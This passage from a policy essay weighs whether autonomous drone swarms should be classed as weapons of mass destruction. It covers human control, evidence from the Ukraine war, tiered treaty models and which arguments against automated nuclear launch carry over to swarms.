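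Kallenborn concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and Schwartz and Horowitz think automated conventional drones carry much smaller risks than automated nuclear launch. Rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose half of the small drones that reach a target each kill one person. An attacker would then need 140,000 drones to get through to kill 70,000 people, the lowest estimate Kallenborn gives for civilian deaths at Hiroshima. If defenders stopped 90% of the drones, the attacker would need to launch 1.4 million. Bigger warheads would reduce these numbers, but a single nuclear weapon killed that many people in 1945. Armies can already scale up an attack by firing more artillery shells, but swarms are new in that a few people might control the whole attack.

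The argument about civilians depends on the state of technology. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might eventually distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, partly because a robot can hold its fire at the risk of its own destruction and doesn't get frightened or angry. In 2020 Kallenborn thought this unlikely in the near term. If Arkin is right, an accurate swarm would no longer meet the second criterion, even if it could kill as many people. Accuracy could also make a swarm worse, because it would help governments use facial recognition to assassinate opponents or carry out ethnic cleansing, which Kallenborn worries about.

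Human control is the other difficulty. Kallenborn does not count a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction if people choose its targets, since he considers such a swarm morally no different from other long-range weapons. But approving each attack becomes impractical as a swarm grows. At ten seconds per attack, one operator would need almost 28 hours to approve 10,000 attacks. Finishing in ten minutes would require 167 operators, each still with only ten seconds per attack. A commander could instead approve a single attack on everything in an area that looks like a tank, but then it is debatable whether a person has chosen the targets. States also struggle to define human control of a nuclear launch, even though a person has to approve only one decision.

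Kallenborn argues that if these swarms are weapons of mass destruction, the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty would apply to them, because both treaties restrict such weapons without defining them. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he recommends that the United States declare that the treaties cover these swarms, but a declaration would not bind governments that read the treaties differently.

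The label could also affect decisions about going to war. In a 2012 Washington Post poll that Kallenborn cites, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. Kallenborn suggests that a 10,000-drone attack on civilians might justify outside intervention, while two drones attacking a military base probably would not. He doubts that anyone could set an exact threshold between them. The label is therefore risky because governments might disagree about whether an attack had crossed the threshold while some of them were considering war.

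### What the drone wars show

Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, up from about 10,000 the year before, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Having enough drones for a very large swarm does not make them one, and the swarms in use are small. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Cipher Brief, that Ukrainian units had used AI-powered swarms more than 100 times, with three to eight drones in each.

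In September 2026 David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, said both sides were still racing to develop swarms. He estimated that defenders could bring down 90% of today's drones but said they had "no defence" against swarms (Hauschild, 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). If he is right, the 90% in the calculation above is too optimistic for a true swarm. His claim has not yet been tested on a large scale in the war.

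Autonomy is spreading faster than swarming. A drone that finds its own target can keep working when jamming cuts the radio link that an ordinary drone needs to reach its pilot. By July 2026 autonomous Ukrainian drones were attacking Russian supply lines, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Nuclear-armed states have mostly found that they could do without automated launch, but an army that gave up autonomous drones might lose battles as a result.

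The war also shows the limits of human control. Black (2025) notes in *Russian Drone Warfare* that Russia has used drones against civilians as well as Ukrainian forces. A human pilot does not protect civilians if the pilot means to kill them. Requiring a human decision prevents some accidents and makes it clearer whom to prosecute, but the laws of war are still needed to protect civilians from deliberate attacks.

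### A partial ban

Kallenborn suggests concentrating on the autonomous weapons that are most dangerous to civilians and least useful to armies, rather than banning all of them. He offers two treaties as models. The Ottawa Convention bans landmines meant for people but not those meant for vehicles, so a similar treaty might cover only machine-learning weapons that target people. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules with different restrictions. Autonomous weapons could be sorted into similar tiers, with ship defences against missiles near the bottom, offensive weapons that target people higher up, and autonomous nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons at the top.

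Military powers are more likely to accept a narrow treaty than the total ban some campaigners want. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, calls for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for fully autonomous swarms to be classified as weapons of mass destruction. If states accepted the ban, classifying swarms this way would add little.

Sorting weapons into tiers is harder than sorting chemicals. A chemical stays in its schedule, but a software update could turn a drone that attacks only vehicles into one that attacks people. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, Kendall (2026), a former US Air Force secretary, favours arms control only if it is "meaningful and enforceable". Kallenborn acknowledges that verification would be very difficult, as it is for launch software. He suggests that states explore control systems that require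 operators to prove their identity, and firing controls kept separate from other networks. Such controls might work on a few hundred missile launchers, but it is hard to imagine inspectors checking them on millions of cheap, single-use drones.

The top tier would be the easiest to agree on, because it requires the least of the states whose agreement matters. Negotiators would therefore do better to keep it out of a general treaty on autonomous weapons, where a disagreement about drones could block a nuclear rule. At UN talks in November 2026, about 100 countries backed binding rules on conventional autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

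### Which arguments carry over

| Argument for banning automated nuclear launch | Uncrewed nuclear carriers | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Drone swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a mistake | Strong, unless a recall order can reach the weapon | Strong, but it counts against human use too | Weaker, since a commander may be able to stop the next wave |
| A false alarm could start the attack | Weak for Poseidon, which has no need to launch within minutes | Weak, since these weapons do not depend on launch on warning | Moderate, mainly for swarms that react to an attack |
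| There are no real wars to learn from | Strong for wartime behaviour, weak for navigation | Beside the point where the weapon is illegal | Weak, because Ukraine produces new data every day |
| Machines could provoke each other | Moderate, if rivals' carriers meet at sea | Weak | Strong, though usually with less at stake |
| Someone should answer for the attack | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The argument about irreversible mistakes is the main one that also applies to uncrewed nuclear carriers, and it supports a rule about what happens after launch. The case for banning chemical and biological weapons never depended on who gives the order. The argument about accountability applies fully to drone swarms, but the claim that a single error could destroy a country does not, so it makes sense for states to regulate swarms by target, place and size.

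Even if drone swarms are not weapons of mass destruction, they could make nuclear war more likely. Horowitz and his co-authors point out that autonomous conventional craft might one day follow or attack submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which would weaken one of the main reasons for leaving retaliation to people. Kallenborn thinks keeping armed swarms off the seabed could reduce this danger. States could agree to do that, or to keep autonomous craft away from one another's missile submarines, without first deciding whether swarms count as weapons of mass destruction.
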